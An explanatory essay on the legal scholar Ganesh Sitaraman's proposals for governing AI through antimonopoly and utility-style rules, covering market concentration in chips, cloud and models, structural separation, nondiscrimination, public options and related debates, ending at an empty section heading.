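# Ganesh Sitaraman on AI monopoly, utility regulation and public AI

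## Ganesh Sitaraman and the legal ideas he applies to AI

Ganesh Sitaraman is an American legal scholar who holds a chair at Vanderbilt Law School and directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA), a research centre. He argues for governing artificial intelligence partly through the structure of its industry: who owns the chips, data centres and models, which other businesses those owners may enter, and whether the public should own some of the infrastructure. His proposals draw on rules that American legislatures, agencies and courts developed for railroads, telephone companies and electric utilities. American law schools had almost stopped teaching this body of law when he and three colleagues published a textbook on it in 2022.

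### Career and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator

Sitaraman studied at Harvard and Cambridge, earned his law degree at Harvard and joined Vanderbilt in 2011. For much of that time he also worked for Elizabeth Warren, the Democratic senator from Massachusetts, who had been his mentor at Harvard Law School. His Vanderbilt University biography, *Ganesh Sitaraman*, lists him as policy director of her 2012 Senate campaign, senior counsel in her Senate office and senior adviser to her 2020 presidential campaign. His books often address the link between economic power and self-government. In *The Crisis of the Middle-Class Constitution* (2017), he argued that the US Constitution depends on a substantial middle class and comes under strain as wealth concentrates.

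Vanderbilt set up the VPA as a six-million-dollar effort inside the Law School, with Sitaraman as founding director. Its first project was an attempt to revive regulation in transport, communications, energy, banking and technology, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Announces Creation of The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator*. The centre aims to move research into policy quickly. On 10 October 2023 it released a paper on the market structure of AI by Sitaraman and the Berkeley law professor Tejas Narechania, an accompanying policy brief, an opinion poll, and a paper by Sitaraman and the VPA analyst Ramsay Eyre. Sitaraman and Eyre proposed a US AI Service, a corps of government technologists who would help agencies use AI and advise regulators, so that the government would not have to rely on consultants and technology companies. Within a month, the team had briefed staff at the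 White House, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress, and Sitaraman had spoken at the Senate's AI Insight Forum, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*.

The survey firm SSRS polled 1,006 American adults on 8–11 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. The figures below come from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023).

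| Position | All | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal agency should regulate the use of AI | 62% | 54% | 59% | 76% |
| Government should regulate big tech companies as public utilities | 76% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Government should break up the big AI companies | 68% | 67% | 65% | 71% |
| A publicly run technology hub should compete with the big AI companies | 73% | 69% | 70% | 84% |
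| Government should build a public hub for researchers instead of paying big tech for access | 81% | 79% | 79% | 84% |
| Government needs its own AI experts, not private contractors | 62% | 44% | 62% | 82% |

The wording matters a good deal here. Before the utility question, respondents read that three companies "have captured the market for processing power", and that utility regulation would mean equal access for small businesses and transparent, uniform prices, but they read nothing about costs. The question about a federal agency had no such introduction, and support was 14 points lower. Republican support fell below half on the only question that raised the objection that government is already too big. But the break-up question did include the companies' claim that they can serve people better with more control, and 68% still favoured a break-up. The poll is therefore decent evidence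 that people in both parties are suspicious of the large firms, but much weaker evidence of whether support for utility regulation would survive a real campaign against it. General support for regulation has lasted. In a separate university survey, reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favour.

### The case against neoliberal regulation

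Sitaraman's view of AI follows from his broader account of what went wrong with American economic policy. *After Neoliberalism* (Sitaraman, 2019), an essay adapted from his book *The Great Democracy*, describes the previous forty years as an era of "deregulation, liberalization, privatization, and austerity". The era began under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, and he says the centre-left had adopted its policies by the mid-1990s.

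His central complaint is that policies sold as promoting competition reduced it. In a longer excerpt from the book in The New Republic, he cites an analysis by *The Economist* that found two-thirds of industries became more concentrated between 1997 and 2012. He adds that the richest 1% of Americans took about 8.5% of national income in 1976 and more than 20% in 2014. Banking is his clearest case. Fewer than ten banks failed each year from 1943 to the mid-1970s. Deregulating savings and loan associations then led to a crisis in under a decade, as did deregulating Wall Street later. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests mostly on timing. Trade and technology changed over the same years, and he does not try to separate their effects from those of deregulation.

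In the excerpt, Sitaraman also criticizes what he calls the technocratic ideology, the habit of leaving an industry's structure alone and asking experts to manage its risks. This criticism bears more directly on AI. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform that followed the 2008 crash. Its Volcker Rule was supposed to stop banks from trading on their own account. Congress could have written a clear rule, like the Depression-era Glass-Steagall regime's separation of commercial and investment banking. Instead, it wrote exceptions that regulators needed hundreds of pages to explain. Sitaraman doubts that regulators can keep up with such a system, partly because they can come to serve the firms they oversee, a problem known as capture. He prefers simple rules about which activities a firm may combine, even if those rules cover slightly too much or too little.

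This rests on Sitaraman's political argument that very unequal societies tend to become oligarchies or fall to demagogues, so a democracy has to disperse economic power as well as hold elections. That puts him close to the law-and-political-economy movement, a group of legal scholars who judge markets by how they distribute power and wealth as well as by their efficiency. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) align themselves with the movement on this point in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*.

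### Antimonopoly and antitrust

Narechania and Sitaraman use "antimonopoly" for all policies that address the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopolies and oligopolies. Antitrust law, which prohibits anticompetitive mergers and conduct, is one such policy. Others include utility regulation, public provision, government investment in an industry, and cooperatives, which are firms owned by their users.

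Antitrust enforcement and ex ante regulation differ partly in timing. An antitrust enforcer usually waits for a firm to do something harmful, then sues it, and may spend years in court. Ex ante regulation sets the terms for a whole industry beforehand. The two also differ in substance, as a 2009 Supreme Court case shows. AT&T owned the lines that carried internet service over telephone wires, and it also sold internet service to households. Rival providers complained that it charged them a high wholesale price for the lines while charging its own retail customers a low price, leaving them no room to compete. The Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to deal with these rivals, and so no obligation to treat them as well as it treated itself. A nondiscrimination rule like those that once governed railroads would have created that obligation.

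One reason courts are cautious is that forcing a company to share its infrastructure may give both the company and its rivals less incentive to invest, as the Supreme Court warned in an earlier telephone case, Verizon v. Trinko. Narechania and Sitaraman want to keep antitrust enforcement, but they think courts have narrowed it too far for it to be enough on its own.

### Networks, platforms and utilities

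The rules they would add come from what Sitaraman and his co-authors call NPU law, the law of networks, platforms and utilities. He wrote a 1,200-page casebook of that name, published in 2022, with Morgan Ricks of Vanderbilt, Shelley Welton of the University of Pennsylvania and Lev Menand of Columbia. *Introduction to the Symposium on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* lists the casebook's subjects as the post, telecommunications, broadband, railroads, airlines, electricity, fuel pipelines, money, computer operating systems, online marketplaces and internet search. Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues planned to add cloud computing and social media in a second edition. Law schools once taught much of this material as "regulated industries", but the subject faded late in the twentieth century as both political parties lost faith in public administration and came to trust markets more.

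In *Lessons from Telecom Regulation for Tech Competition Policy*, Nuechterlein and Shelanski (2025) use the early telephone to explain why these industries tend to concentrate. Suppose two unconnected companies serve a city in 1900, and one has 80% of the lines. New customers will choose the larger one because most of the people they want to call are on it, and each new customer makes the smaller network even less attractive. Economists call this a network effect. A large network can also undersell a small one, because a company must dig trenches and lay wires before it can serve anyone, but then spends very little to add each customer. Finally, customers dislike switching, particularly if they would lose a familiar phone number.

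NPU law constrains such firms directly, because competition may not discipline them. Under structural separation, a firm that runs infrastructure may not own businesses that depend on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, barred railroads from hauling most goods in which they had a stake, so they could not favour their own freight. Nondiscrimination rules let the firm keep both businesses but require it to serve all customers on equal terms, often at published prices. Interoperability rules make rival systems work together, as when telephone companies must connect each other's calls. Regulators have also set prices and, more controversially, kept new firms out.

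That last practice makes sense only in light of the law's purposes, which Narechania and Sitaraman list as building infrastructure at scale, keeping service continuous, preventing abuse by dominant firms, avoiding destructive competition, spreading access, promoting commerce and sustaining democracy. These goals go beyond low prices, and some of them conflict. A railroad that must charge the same fare on a busy route and a quiet one needs its profits from the first to pay for the second. If a newcomer may serve only the busy route, the railroad loses the profits that fund the quiet one. This is the traditional argument for restricting entry.

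Scholars dispute how far the category extends. Macey and Lakier, in *What Are Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, point out that food and healthcare also move through networks and are at least as essential as search engines, yet the casebook omits both. In their January 2023 reply, *Concluding Thoughts*, Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues describe themselves as "pragmatists, not essentialists" and say that industries can have more or less of the relevant character. They mention AI and semiconductor foundries as open questions. On this approach, AI's status depends on how the industry works rather than on a definition.

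### Capture and the record of regulated industries

Macey and Lakier's more serious objection is that utility regulation is hard to run well. They use electricity as their test because American electric utilities still operate under nearly all the traditional rules. Samuel Insull, president of the Chicago Edison Company, was an early champion of those rules and began asking for exclusive territories in 1898. Regulation would protect him from competitors, and it suited him better than city ownership. When his empire collapsed in the Great Depression, it became clear that holding companies had exposed customers who could not go elsewhere to the risks of their other ventures. Macey and Lakier find similar behaviour today. Regulated utilities buy coal from their own affiliates at above-market prices, and they invoke their exclusive franchises to block rooftop solar power and energy-efficiency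 programmes.

Ricks and colleagues respond by asking, "administrable compared to what?" They argue that markets need supervision too and that deregulated ones have often gone badly. Research on states that let households choose their electricity supplier found that low-income customers paid systematically higher prices than richer customers in the same market. Ricks and colleagues add that structural separation avoids much of the difficulty, because a regulator can see whether a company owns a forbidden business far more easily than it can judge whether the company is treating a competitor fairly.

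This is a good answer to part of the objection. A utility that overpays its own coal affiliate is exploiting a combination of businesses that a separation rule could ban. But the answer doesn't cover the fights over rooftop solar, where the utility uses the exclusive franchise that regulation granted it. Ricks and colleagues say they neither endorse nor reject entry restrictions in general. Price-setting and nondiscrimination rules also still need alert, well-funded officials, and Narechania and Sitaraman concede that nondiscrimination is harder to police than separation. The capture objection is therefore much stronger against these tools than against separation rules.

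Jonathan Nuechterlein and Howard Shelanski, who both worked at the Federal Communications Commission around the turn of the century, describe another problem that competent officials would not solve. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 made local telephone monopolies lease parts of their networks to new competitors at low regulated rates. A decade of litigation followed, and both the monopolies and the new competitors had less reason to build their own networks. Cable and wireless firms that had built their own networks finally broke the monopolies. The same Act successfully let customers keep their phone numbers when they changed provider, at little cost.

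Narechania and Sitaraman draw a more positive lesson from the same industry. They argue that rules preventing the owners of internet lines from controlling the services that ran over them helped those services to flourish. Both accounts can be true. A company that can lease a rival's network has a reason not to build its own, while a rule against favouritism protects businesses that were never going to lay cable. Sitaraman's case is stronger for rules against favouritism than for mandatory sharing among direct competitors.

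### The public option

Government can also respond to capture by providing the service itself. In *The Public Option* (2019), Sitaraman and the Yale law professor Anne Alstott examine services that government offers to everyone at an affordable price. These services "coexist with private alternatives", according to Vanderbilt University's *Public options can strengthen society* (2019). For example, anyone can borrow a novel from a public library, and anyone who would rather own a copy can go to a bookshop.

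If the city closed the library and paid a bookseller to lend books, that would be a government contract, with public money going to a private supplier. If it closed the bookshops instead, the library would be a state monopoly, like the courts and the printing of money. VPA's 2023 poll drew the first of these contrasts when it asked whether government should pay technology companies for AI access or run its own hub. A hub only for scientists would fit the book's definition loosely, though, because the definition calls for universal access.

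Sitaraman and Alstott think public options resist capture fairly well. Robert Kuttner, co-editor of *The American Prospect*, challenged them with an example from their own book, in which private carriers persuaded Congress to limit the Postal Service's ability to innovate. They replied that Social Security and Medicare are hard to cut because people understand, use and defend them. In *Public Futility*, her review of the book, Williamson calls it "profoundly naïve" to expect large companies to compete fairly with a public service when they could undermine it. Popularity probably protects a programme that pays a pension to most voters, but it would give much less protection to a service with a few thousand specialist users.

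Williamson also complains that Sitaraman and Alstott never explain when a state monopoly would be better than a public option. The interview with Kuttner partly answers this. They accept a single provider, either publicly owned or privately owned and regulated, where duplicate pipes or power lines would be wasteful. They favour a public option where competition is workable and every citizen needs the service. They did not apply the idea to all technology. They said a public data commons might be possible, but they saw no clear case for a public Facebook, which democracy might not need and which would raise free-speech problems as soon as the government limited what people could post.

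## The argument that the AI industry is too concentrated

In their 2024 article for the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the AI industry is enough like the railroads for rules written for railroads to suit it. They claim that a few firms control the lower layers of the AI supply chain, and that high costs and other barriers will keep most newcomers out. They expect these firms to raise prices, favour their own products and gain political power. In their view, antitrust suits are too slow and too narrow to prevent this, and the firms will become too entrenched to regulate if governments wait.

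### The four layers

The authors call this supply chain the AI stack, and chips are its bottom layer. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. To make the most advanced chips, TSMC needs lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. They cost up to $200 million each, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The second layer is cloud computing, in which customers rent computers in a provider's data centres over the internet. The third layer includes the models, the data used to train them, and the ways outside developers get access to them. Developers can download some models from websites called model hubs. They can use others only through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model that the owner keeps private. The top layer is applications such as ChatGPT. A subscriber who chose GPT-4 in ChatGPT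 in 2023 used all four layers, because the application called on that model, which ran in Microsoft's data centres on chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC.

The table compares the article's figures with later ones. The 2026 manufacturing shares are estimates by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The later Nvidia figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), and the cloud shares come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, an early 2025 post for the LPE Project's blog, Sitaraman still described ASML as the only supplier.

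| Part of the stack | Figure in the article | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML is the only supplier | No change (early 2025) |
| Contract chip manufacturing | TSMC 58.5%, Samsung 15.8% (2022) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC of China 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) |
| AI chip design | Nvidia 80–95% of the GPU business for AI (2023) | Nvidia about 60% of all AI computing power (November 2026) |
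| Cloud computing | Amazon 30–40%, Microsoft near 20%, Google further behind | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% (third quarter of 2026) |

TSMC's position has strengthened. Its market share covers chips of every kind, including those for phones and cars, but according to the article, only Samsung could make comparably small chips, and Samsung has since lost more than half its share.

The drop in Nvidia's figure is harder to interpret because the estimates count different things. The earlier ones counted graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose chips that Nvidia sells. The newer one counts all AI computing power, including the specialized chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. By this measure, the research group Epoch AI also puts Nvidia's share at over 60%. However, Epoch AI has data on Google's chips only from 2023 and on Amazon's only from 2024, so its figures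 overstate Nvidia's earlier share and can't show how much that share has fallen. According to Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, Nvidia still dominates the market for high-end data-centre chips. Narechania and Sitaraman had expected the big technology companies' own chips to gain the most ground in inference, the running of finished models, because inference tasks can be repetitive enough to suit specialized hardware. Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reported instead that Nvidia was extending its dominance from training into inference.

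Cloud computing looks like a stable oligopoly, although Amazon's lead is shrinking. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61% of the market in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. Their combined share in 2026 was again 61%, although quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $168 billion over those three years.

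Narechania and Sitaraman's 2023 draft called parts of the supply chain "already monopolistic or oligopolistic", while the published abstract uses "highly concentrated". Neither phrase fits every layer equally well. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. Synergy's 2026 cloud figures give roughly 1,350, below the 1,800 at which the 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated. TSMC's share alone gives more than 5,200. But general cloud spending may be the wrong thing to measure, because AI developers specifically need AI chips. Epoch AI's figures on AI computing power support Narechania and Sitaraman's argument better than the cloud shares they relied on. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

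### Why concentration might last

Capital cost is the simplest barrier to entry. Meta used $25 million worth of Nvidia chips to train one of its early models, and running a popular model costs far more than training it. Adding ChatGPT-style answers to Google's search engine would have required $80 billion of hardware, according to one 2023 estimate. Epoch AI now puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

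Customers also find it hard to leave a cloud provider. They may have to rewrite software, hire people who know the new system and pay "egress fees" to take their data out. Some businesses said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to move. Network effects add to the problem, since developers write tools for the most popular cloud and those tools attract more customers.

The last barrier the authors described is specific to machine learning. The company with the first successful product uses data from its users to improve the product, which attracts more users. Narechania had argued in 2022 that this could give the first company an "insurmountable lead". The authors concluded from these barriers that perhaps many fields would end up with only one or a few foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular uses.

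Later events support the argument from cost much better than the argument from data. ChatGPT had an enormous head start in users, yet by late 2026 Anthropic and Google had models that rivalled OpenAI's best. The authors limited the argument from data to some models, particularly those that keep learning from use, and it may still hold for those. Their forecast of "one or a few" models is also loose enough to fit three leading developers. But three strong rivals compete on price and quality as a monopolist wouldn't, and most of the harms the authors predict at this layer depend on customers having almost no alternatives.

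High costs have not kept out very rich newcomers either. SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI in 2026, now has 3% of the cloud market and Anthropic has 2%, according to Haranas. Both entered Synergy's top ten for the first time that autumn. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects consolidation and thinks many newcomers will struggle to make a profit. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, so a company that starts selling cloud services may still rent chips from the older providers it competes with.

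### What concentration could do

Narechania and Sitaraman expect dominant AI firms to behave as dominant firms have in other infrastructure industries. A sole supplier can charge more, or serve some customers before others. TSMC gave Apple priority over makers of networking and computer chips during the shortages of the early 2020s. Cloud providers earned margins of around 30%, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that fifty large software companies could add about $100 billion to their combined market value by running their own systems instead of using the cloud.

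Self-preferencing is a greater worry in a vertically integrated industry. A company that sells access to its model might charge outside developers more than it charges its own application team, or give that team a new version early. In 2023, Microsoft reportedly threatened to cut off search companies that licensed its data if they used the data to train their own AI. Nvidia reportedly preferred not to give large allocations of scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it.

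An infrastructure company can also copy its customers' products. Amazon launched a database service in 2019 modelled on MongoDB, an open-source product. Investors who expect such copying may avoid start-ups in any market that a dominant platform could enter, which venture capitalists call the "kill zone". Lock-in makes it harder for customers to punish bad behaviour by leaving. Quality can also suffer. A company whose cancer-diagnosis software has no serious rival, for example, has less reason to make it more accurate. The authors do not claim that competition would reliably fix problems such as biased software.

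They also warn that a war over Taiwan or a failure at one cloud provider could disable many services at once. The profits would go to a small number of shareholders, executives and engineers, who could use their wealth to influence policy well beyond AI. If most sources of information drew on the same few models, a handful of companies could also affect which information people see.

This part of the argument is still mostly a prediction. The examples come largely from phones, databases and search, and the reports about Nvidia's allocations were informal. The authors acknowledge that it is not obvious that ASML has abused its position. Their reasoning from precedent is still sensible, because these firms have the same opportunities and incentives as earlier infrastructure companies. The link to inequality is weaker. A competitive AI industry could also enrich investors and displace workers,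 so reducing concentration might do little about either.

Vertical integration has developed much as the authors forecast. They described Google as active from chips to applications and saw Nvidia moving into cloud services. According to Epoch AI, Google owned more AI computing power than any other company by the end of 2025, mostly because of its own chips. xAI and Anthropic have since become cloud sellers as well as model developers.

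Google and Amazon are Nvidia's most important competitors because they design chips for their own data centres. The authors would prefer several independent chip suppliers that own nothing further up the stack. But they concede that designing chips and data centres together may bring real technical benefits, and that outsiders can't easily tell these benefits from excuses for shutting out rivals. They therefore would not yet ban companies from combining the two.

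### Why the authors do not rely on antitrust

American antitrust law prohibits some of this conduct, but the Supreme Court has made such cases hard to win. In predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until a competitor gives up, then raises its prices. The Court ruled in Brooke Group (1993) that a competitor who sues must also show that the company was likely to recover its losses later. A young cloud company struggling to survive would therefore have to prove what its much larger rival could earn in the future.

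The plaintiffs in linkLine, the 2009 case about internet lines, accused AT&T of a price squeeze, in which it charged rivals high wholesale prices and its own customers low retail prices. The Court found no antitrust duty to deal with rivals, so a cloud provider could probably charge an independent model developer high rates for computing power while undercutting the developer with its own model.

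The developer might argue that the cloud is an "essential facility". Under that doctrine, a monopolist must give reasonable access to something that competitors need and cannot feasibly duplicate, if sharing it is practical. In Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court was sceptical of the doctrine, though it neither adopted nor rejected it. Even a sympathetic judge might now hesitate, because defendants can point to xAI and Anthropic as proof that competitors can enter the cloud market.

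Enforcers must also sue one company at a time, and by the time they win, customers may have settled on the dominant product. Private companies may not sue at all if they depend on the defendant for chips or computing power. Narechania and Sitaraman accept the legal scholar Tim Wu's point that a few big cases can deter other firms, but they prefer agencies that have technical staff and can write rules for the whole industry and revise them later.

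They are right about how narrow the case law is, and ex ante rules would clearly help against price squeezes and refusals to deal. Such rules would help less with predatory pricing. A dominant company that offers everyone the same below-cost price is not discriminating, and a regulator would have as much trouble as a court in telling predation from an ordinary attempt to build a new business at a loss.

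### Whether to wait

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends "permissionless innovation", the view that companies should be free to launch AI products without prior approval and that the law should respond if harm follows. A related objection is that the technology moves too fast for regulators to keep up.

Narechania and Sitaraman reply with David Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, regulators know too little about it to act well. By the time regulators understand it, the companies are powerful enough to block them. Narechania and Sitaraman think AI regulators can escape the dilemma because the industry's structure changes much more slowly than its products. For example, a new model may appear every few months but still need chips from the same factory.

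The figures since 2023 support this for chip manufacturing and, to a lesser extent, for the cloud, but not for models, where the leading companies and their relative positions have kept changing. The case for acting early is therefore good at the bottom of the stack and fairly poor higher up, where the market could easily change before a regulator finishes writing the rules.

On innovation, Thierer and Sitaraman are partly talking about different companies. A start-up that builds on another firm's cloud or model already needs that firm's permission. Rules that guarantee access would give the start-up more freedom to experiment, much as the rules on internet lines helped online services. Thierer's objection is stronger against a licence that every developer must obtain. It also applies to infrastructure, because investors are putting huge sums into data centres under the present light rules,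 and some might invest less if they had to share those data centres with rivals on equal terms.

Neither side has decisive evidence. The authors acknowledge that AI applications appear to be booming, and in 2025 Sitaraman still called the application layer competitive, "at least at the moment". This counts against the idea that concentration is already blocking new products, although nobody can count the start-ups that investors declined to fund.

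### Open models and DeepSeek

If anyone can download and run a capable model, the companies that own private models lose some of their power. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that open models would help combat market concentration, promote competition and distribute power. Narechania and Sitaraman think this claim is overstated, for four reasons.

1. Openness is a matter of degree. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, for example, requires the company's approval for any application with more than 700 million users.
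2. Open models do nothing about concentration in chips and cloud computing.
3. Developers of open models depend on companies in those lower layers, which can promote their own models instead. The authors cite Linux and the Firefox browser as open products that never displaced those of the big integrated companies.
4. A dominant firm can use openness to its own advantage. Google's open-source Android attracted developers, yet Google and Apple still share the market for phone operating systems between them.

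The authors added that open models "may quickly fall behind" private ones. That forecast now looks wrong. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, and in late 2026 the best open models, also Chinese, trail the best private models by only a few months. Such a model is good enough for many businesses. They can adapt it and move it from one cloud to another, which limits what owners of private models can charge them. Customers who need the strongest model still have few suppliers.

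Bommasani and colleagues were therefore largely right about competition between models. Their view does not rebut the point about chips and cloud computing, because a business that downloads a free model must still buy or rent the hardware to run it. The point about strategic openness also looks sound, because Alibaba, a major publisher of open models, has 4% of the global cloud market and can profit when more people need computing power.

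DeepSeek's success led some American policymakers to conclude that regulation would only slow their own companies. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said "excessive regulation" kept new companies out. Sitaraman responded to both arguments in his LPE Project post, writing that DeepSeek had met or exceeded the performance of the American giants "with a fraction of the resources" and caught them unprepared. He took this as a warning against relying on unregulated national champions, since firms without serious competitors tend to innovate less.

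DeepSeek fits that argument about complacency, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2024 article. If a small company could come so close to the leaders, the cost of developing a model was a weaker barrier than Sitaraman and Narechania had suggested. Sitaraman partly adjusts for this by calling the model layer "more competitive" than the layers below it, though he adds that even the newer American developers are "well-resourced juggernauts". Vance's objection also applies to only some kinds of regulation. Rules that burden every AI company alike can protect incumbents, who can best afford to comply. But a duty that falls only on the largest chip and cloud companies would impose no direct cost on a new model developer and could make computing power easier for it to obtain.

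## Utility-style rules for AI companies and the safety objection

Narechania and Sitaraman offer lawmakers a set of tools rather than a draft bill. Courts could create some of the rules by extending the common law on businesses that must serve everyone, agencies could write others under statutes they already enforce, and Congress could enact any of them. Narechania and Sitaraman don't choose among these routes and focus on which rule would suit which layer of the AI stack.

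### Structural separation

Their main proposal would apply the principle of the Hepburn Act, the 1906 railroad law, to cloud computing by barring cloud companies from owning businesses that develop models or applications. A cloud company would then sell computing power to all kinds of users, much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no model of its own to favour. The authors think it would also work harder on its cloud services, because it could no longer grow by moving into its customers' markets.

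In late 2026 this rule would break up some of the largest companies in the industry. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models. SpaceX, which only recently became a significant cloud seller, would have to stop selling cloud services or stop developing models, unless lawmakers exempted small providers. The rule would also need to cover investments, as the Hepburn Act did. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's funding as well as its computing power, so a ban on outright ownership alone would leave Microsoft with a reason to favour OpenAI over other developers. But a ban on investment would deprive developers of some of their richest backers, which could lead to fewer strong models.

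Narechania and Sitaraman would not extend this rule to chips for now. Sitaraman is less cautious in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, where he and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, suggest separating chip makers, cloud providers and model developers from one another. That would stop Google and Amazon from designing chips for their own data centres, and those chips are Nvidia's most important competition. Unless the chip teams could survive as independent companies, the stricter rule might strengthen Nvidia, the most powerful chip designer. That risk makes the position in Narechania and Sitaraman's 2024 article easier to defend.

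### Nondiscrimination and price regulation

A nondiscrimination rule would let a cloud company keep its model business, but the rule has to cover both access and price. If the company had to accept every customer but could set any price, it could drive a rival away by charging ten times the normal rate. Regulated firms therefore had to file public price lists, called tariffs, and charge everyone the same.

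The authors would apply such rules at every layer below applications. Cloud companies would publish uniform prices and accept all customers. Owners of models and commercial data collections would have to serve outside developers, and chip designers and manufacturers would have to serve customers equally while chips remain scarce. The chip rule would probably be the hardest to apply, because equal prices don't determine who gets chips when there aren't enough. The authors don't say whether a regulator should ration them by order date, customer size or public purpose.

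They consider nondiscrimination a second-best answer to self-preferencing because it is harder to enforce than separation. The regulator has to audit how the company treats each customer, or wait for complaints from customers who may be afraid to report a company they depend on. A separated company may still need a nondiscrimination rule, because it could refuse or overcharge a customer even if it doesn't compete with them.

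Regulators have sometimes gone further and set the price themselves, usually at a level that covers the company's costs and a reasonable return on its investment. That prevents a monopolist from restricting supply to raise prices. In AI, the regulator would have to estimate the cost of equipment that loses value quickly, and a cap that was too low would discourage new data centres during a shortage.

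### Interoperability

As a precedent for interoperability rules, the authors cite the rule that let telephone customers keep their numbers when they changed carriers, which forced companies to build a shared system for transferring numbers. In AI, a common API would let a developer whose software uses an OpenAI model switch to a Google model without rewriting the software. Similar rules for cloud computing would let a company train a model on one provider's machines and run it on another's. The computer scientists Ion Stoica and Scott Shenker have proposed such a system, called Sky Computing. These rules seem to impose a fairly small burden, since they don't restrict ownership or prices. Their main drawback is that a provider with a new feature may have to wait until the common standard supports it.

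In federated learning, a more ambitious idea, several companies train one shared model without handing over their data. Each company improves a copy of the model using its own data and sends back only the changes, which a central system combines into a new version for everyone. If rivals had to train this way, the company with the most users couldn't keep all the benefit of training on those users' data.

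The authors admit that such a rule would have to deal with personal data, which is hard to anonymize reliably. The rule has other problems too. Companies can't simply combine changes to models with different designs, so they would have to agree on one model, and would then have less to compete over. A company would also have less reason to gather good data if its rivals shared the results. The advantage from user data that the rule targets now looks smaller than the authors thought.

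### How each rule would affect a start-up

In a hypothetical example, a start-up sells an AI service to businesses, and each customer requires one unit of computing and $20 of other costs. A cloud company spends $100 to supply the unit and charges the start-up $130, so the start-up spends $150 per customer. The cloud company's model division also sells a competing service with the same other costs, so the company spends only $120 per customer. If it charges $140, it makes $20 per customer, but the start-up would lose $10 per customer at that price.

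A nondiscrimination rule would require the cloud company to charge its own division $130 as well. The division's accounts would then show a loss of $10 per customer. But the $130 stays within the company, and its cloud business records a $30 profit on the same unit, so the company as a whole still makes $20. The rule would protect the start-up from being refused service or charged more than other outside customers, but it wouldn't end the squeeze.

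| Rule | Start-up's cost per customer | Competing owner's cost per customer | Result at a price of $140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $150 | $120 | Start-up loses $10; cloud company makes $20 |
| Equal listed price of $130 | $150 | $120 | No change |
| Separation, with a new owner for the division | $150 | $150 | Both services lose $10 |
| Price cap of $110 | $130 | $120 | Start-up makes $10; cloud company makes $20 |
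| Easy switching to another cloud that charges $115 | $135 | $120 | Start-up makes $5; cloud company makes $20 |

Separation ends the squeeze because the division's new owner would actually have to pay the $130. However, neither service could keep charging $140, so customers would pay more, at least until cloud prices fell. Without splitting the company, a regulator could instead require its division to charge at least $150, enough to cover the listed price and the other costs. Telephone regulators used this kind of rule, called imputation. It would also raise prices for customers, and it depends on accurate accounts.

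The squeeze also costs the cloud company $10, because it would earn $30 on the computing if the start-up served the customer and earns only $20 by undercutting the start-up. It would benefit only if it expected the start-up to give up, or if it wanted something else from the customer, such as data. For this reason, some economists doubt that monopolists often try to take over neighbouring markets. Narechania and Sitaraman think even these sceptics might see a danger in AI, where the owner of a platform can hold up other companies' products to extract more money.

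### Subsidies, cooperatives and licences

The authors also want the government to consider competition when it spends money on industry. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductors, and officials planned at least two large manufacturing clusters but did not promise that two independent companies would run them. Subsidizing a dominant company may extend its lead.

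Cooperatives have less reason to charge monopoly prices, because excess profit goes back to the people who paid it. The authors suggest a research cloud that universities, non-profit groups and government would own together. More speculatively, they imagine a model in which people earn a share by contributing data. The research cloud seems practical because its members would have similar needs. It is much less clear how a cooperative would raise the billions of dollars that a leading model requires.

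Sitaraman and Narechania's 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, included licensing among the utility rules. A developer might need approval before offering certain models, much as makers of medical AI need it from the Food and Drug Administration. Cloud companies might have to check who their customers are, as banks do. Applications might have to register with the model or cloud they use, so that officials could trace dangerous applications.

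The brief also suggested that limits on entry might prevent wasteful investment in models. Railroads once built competing tracks at great cost, then cut prices until many went bankrupt or merged. Using licences to keep companies out fits badly with the rest of the programme, which helps companies enter the market. The 2024 article has no separate section on licensing and treats it mainly as a way to screen users.

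### The case for having few developers

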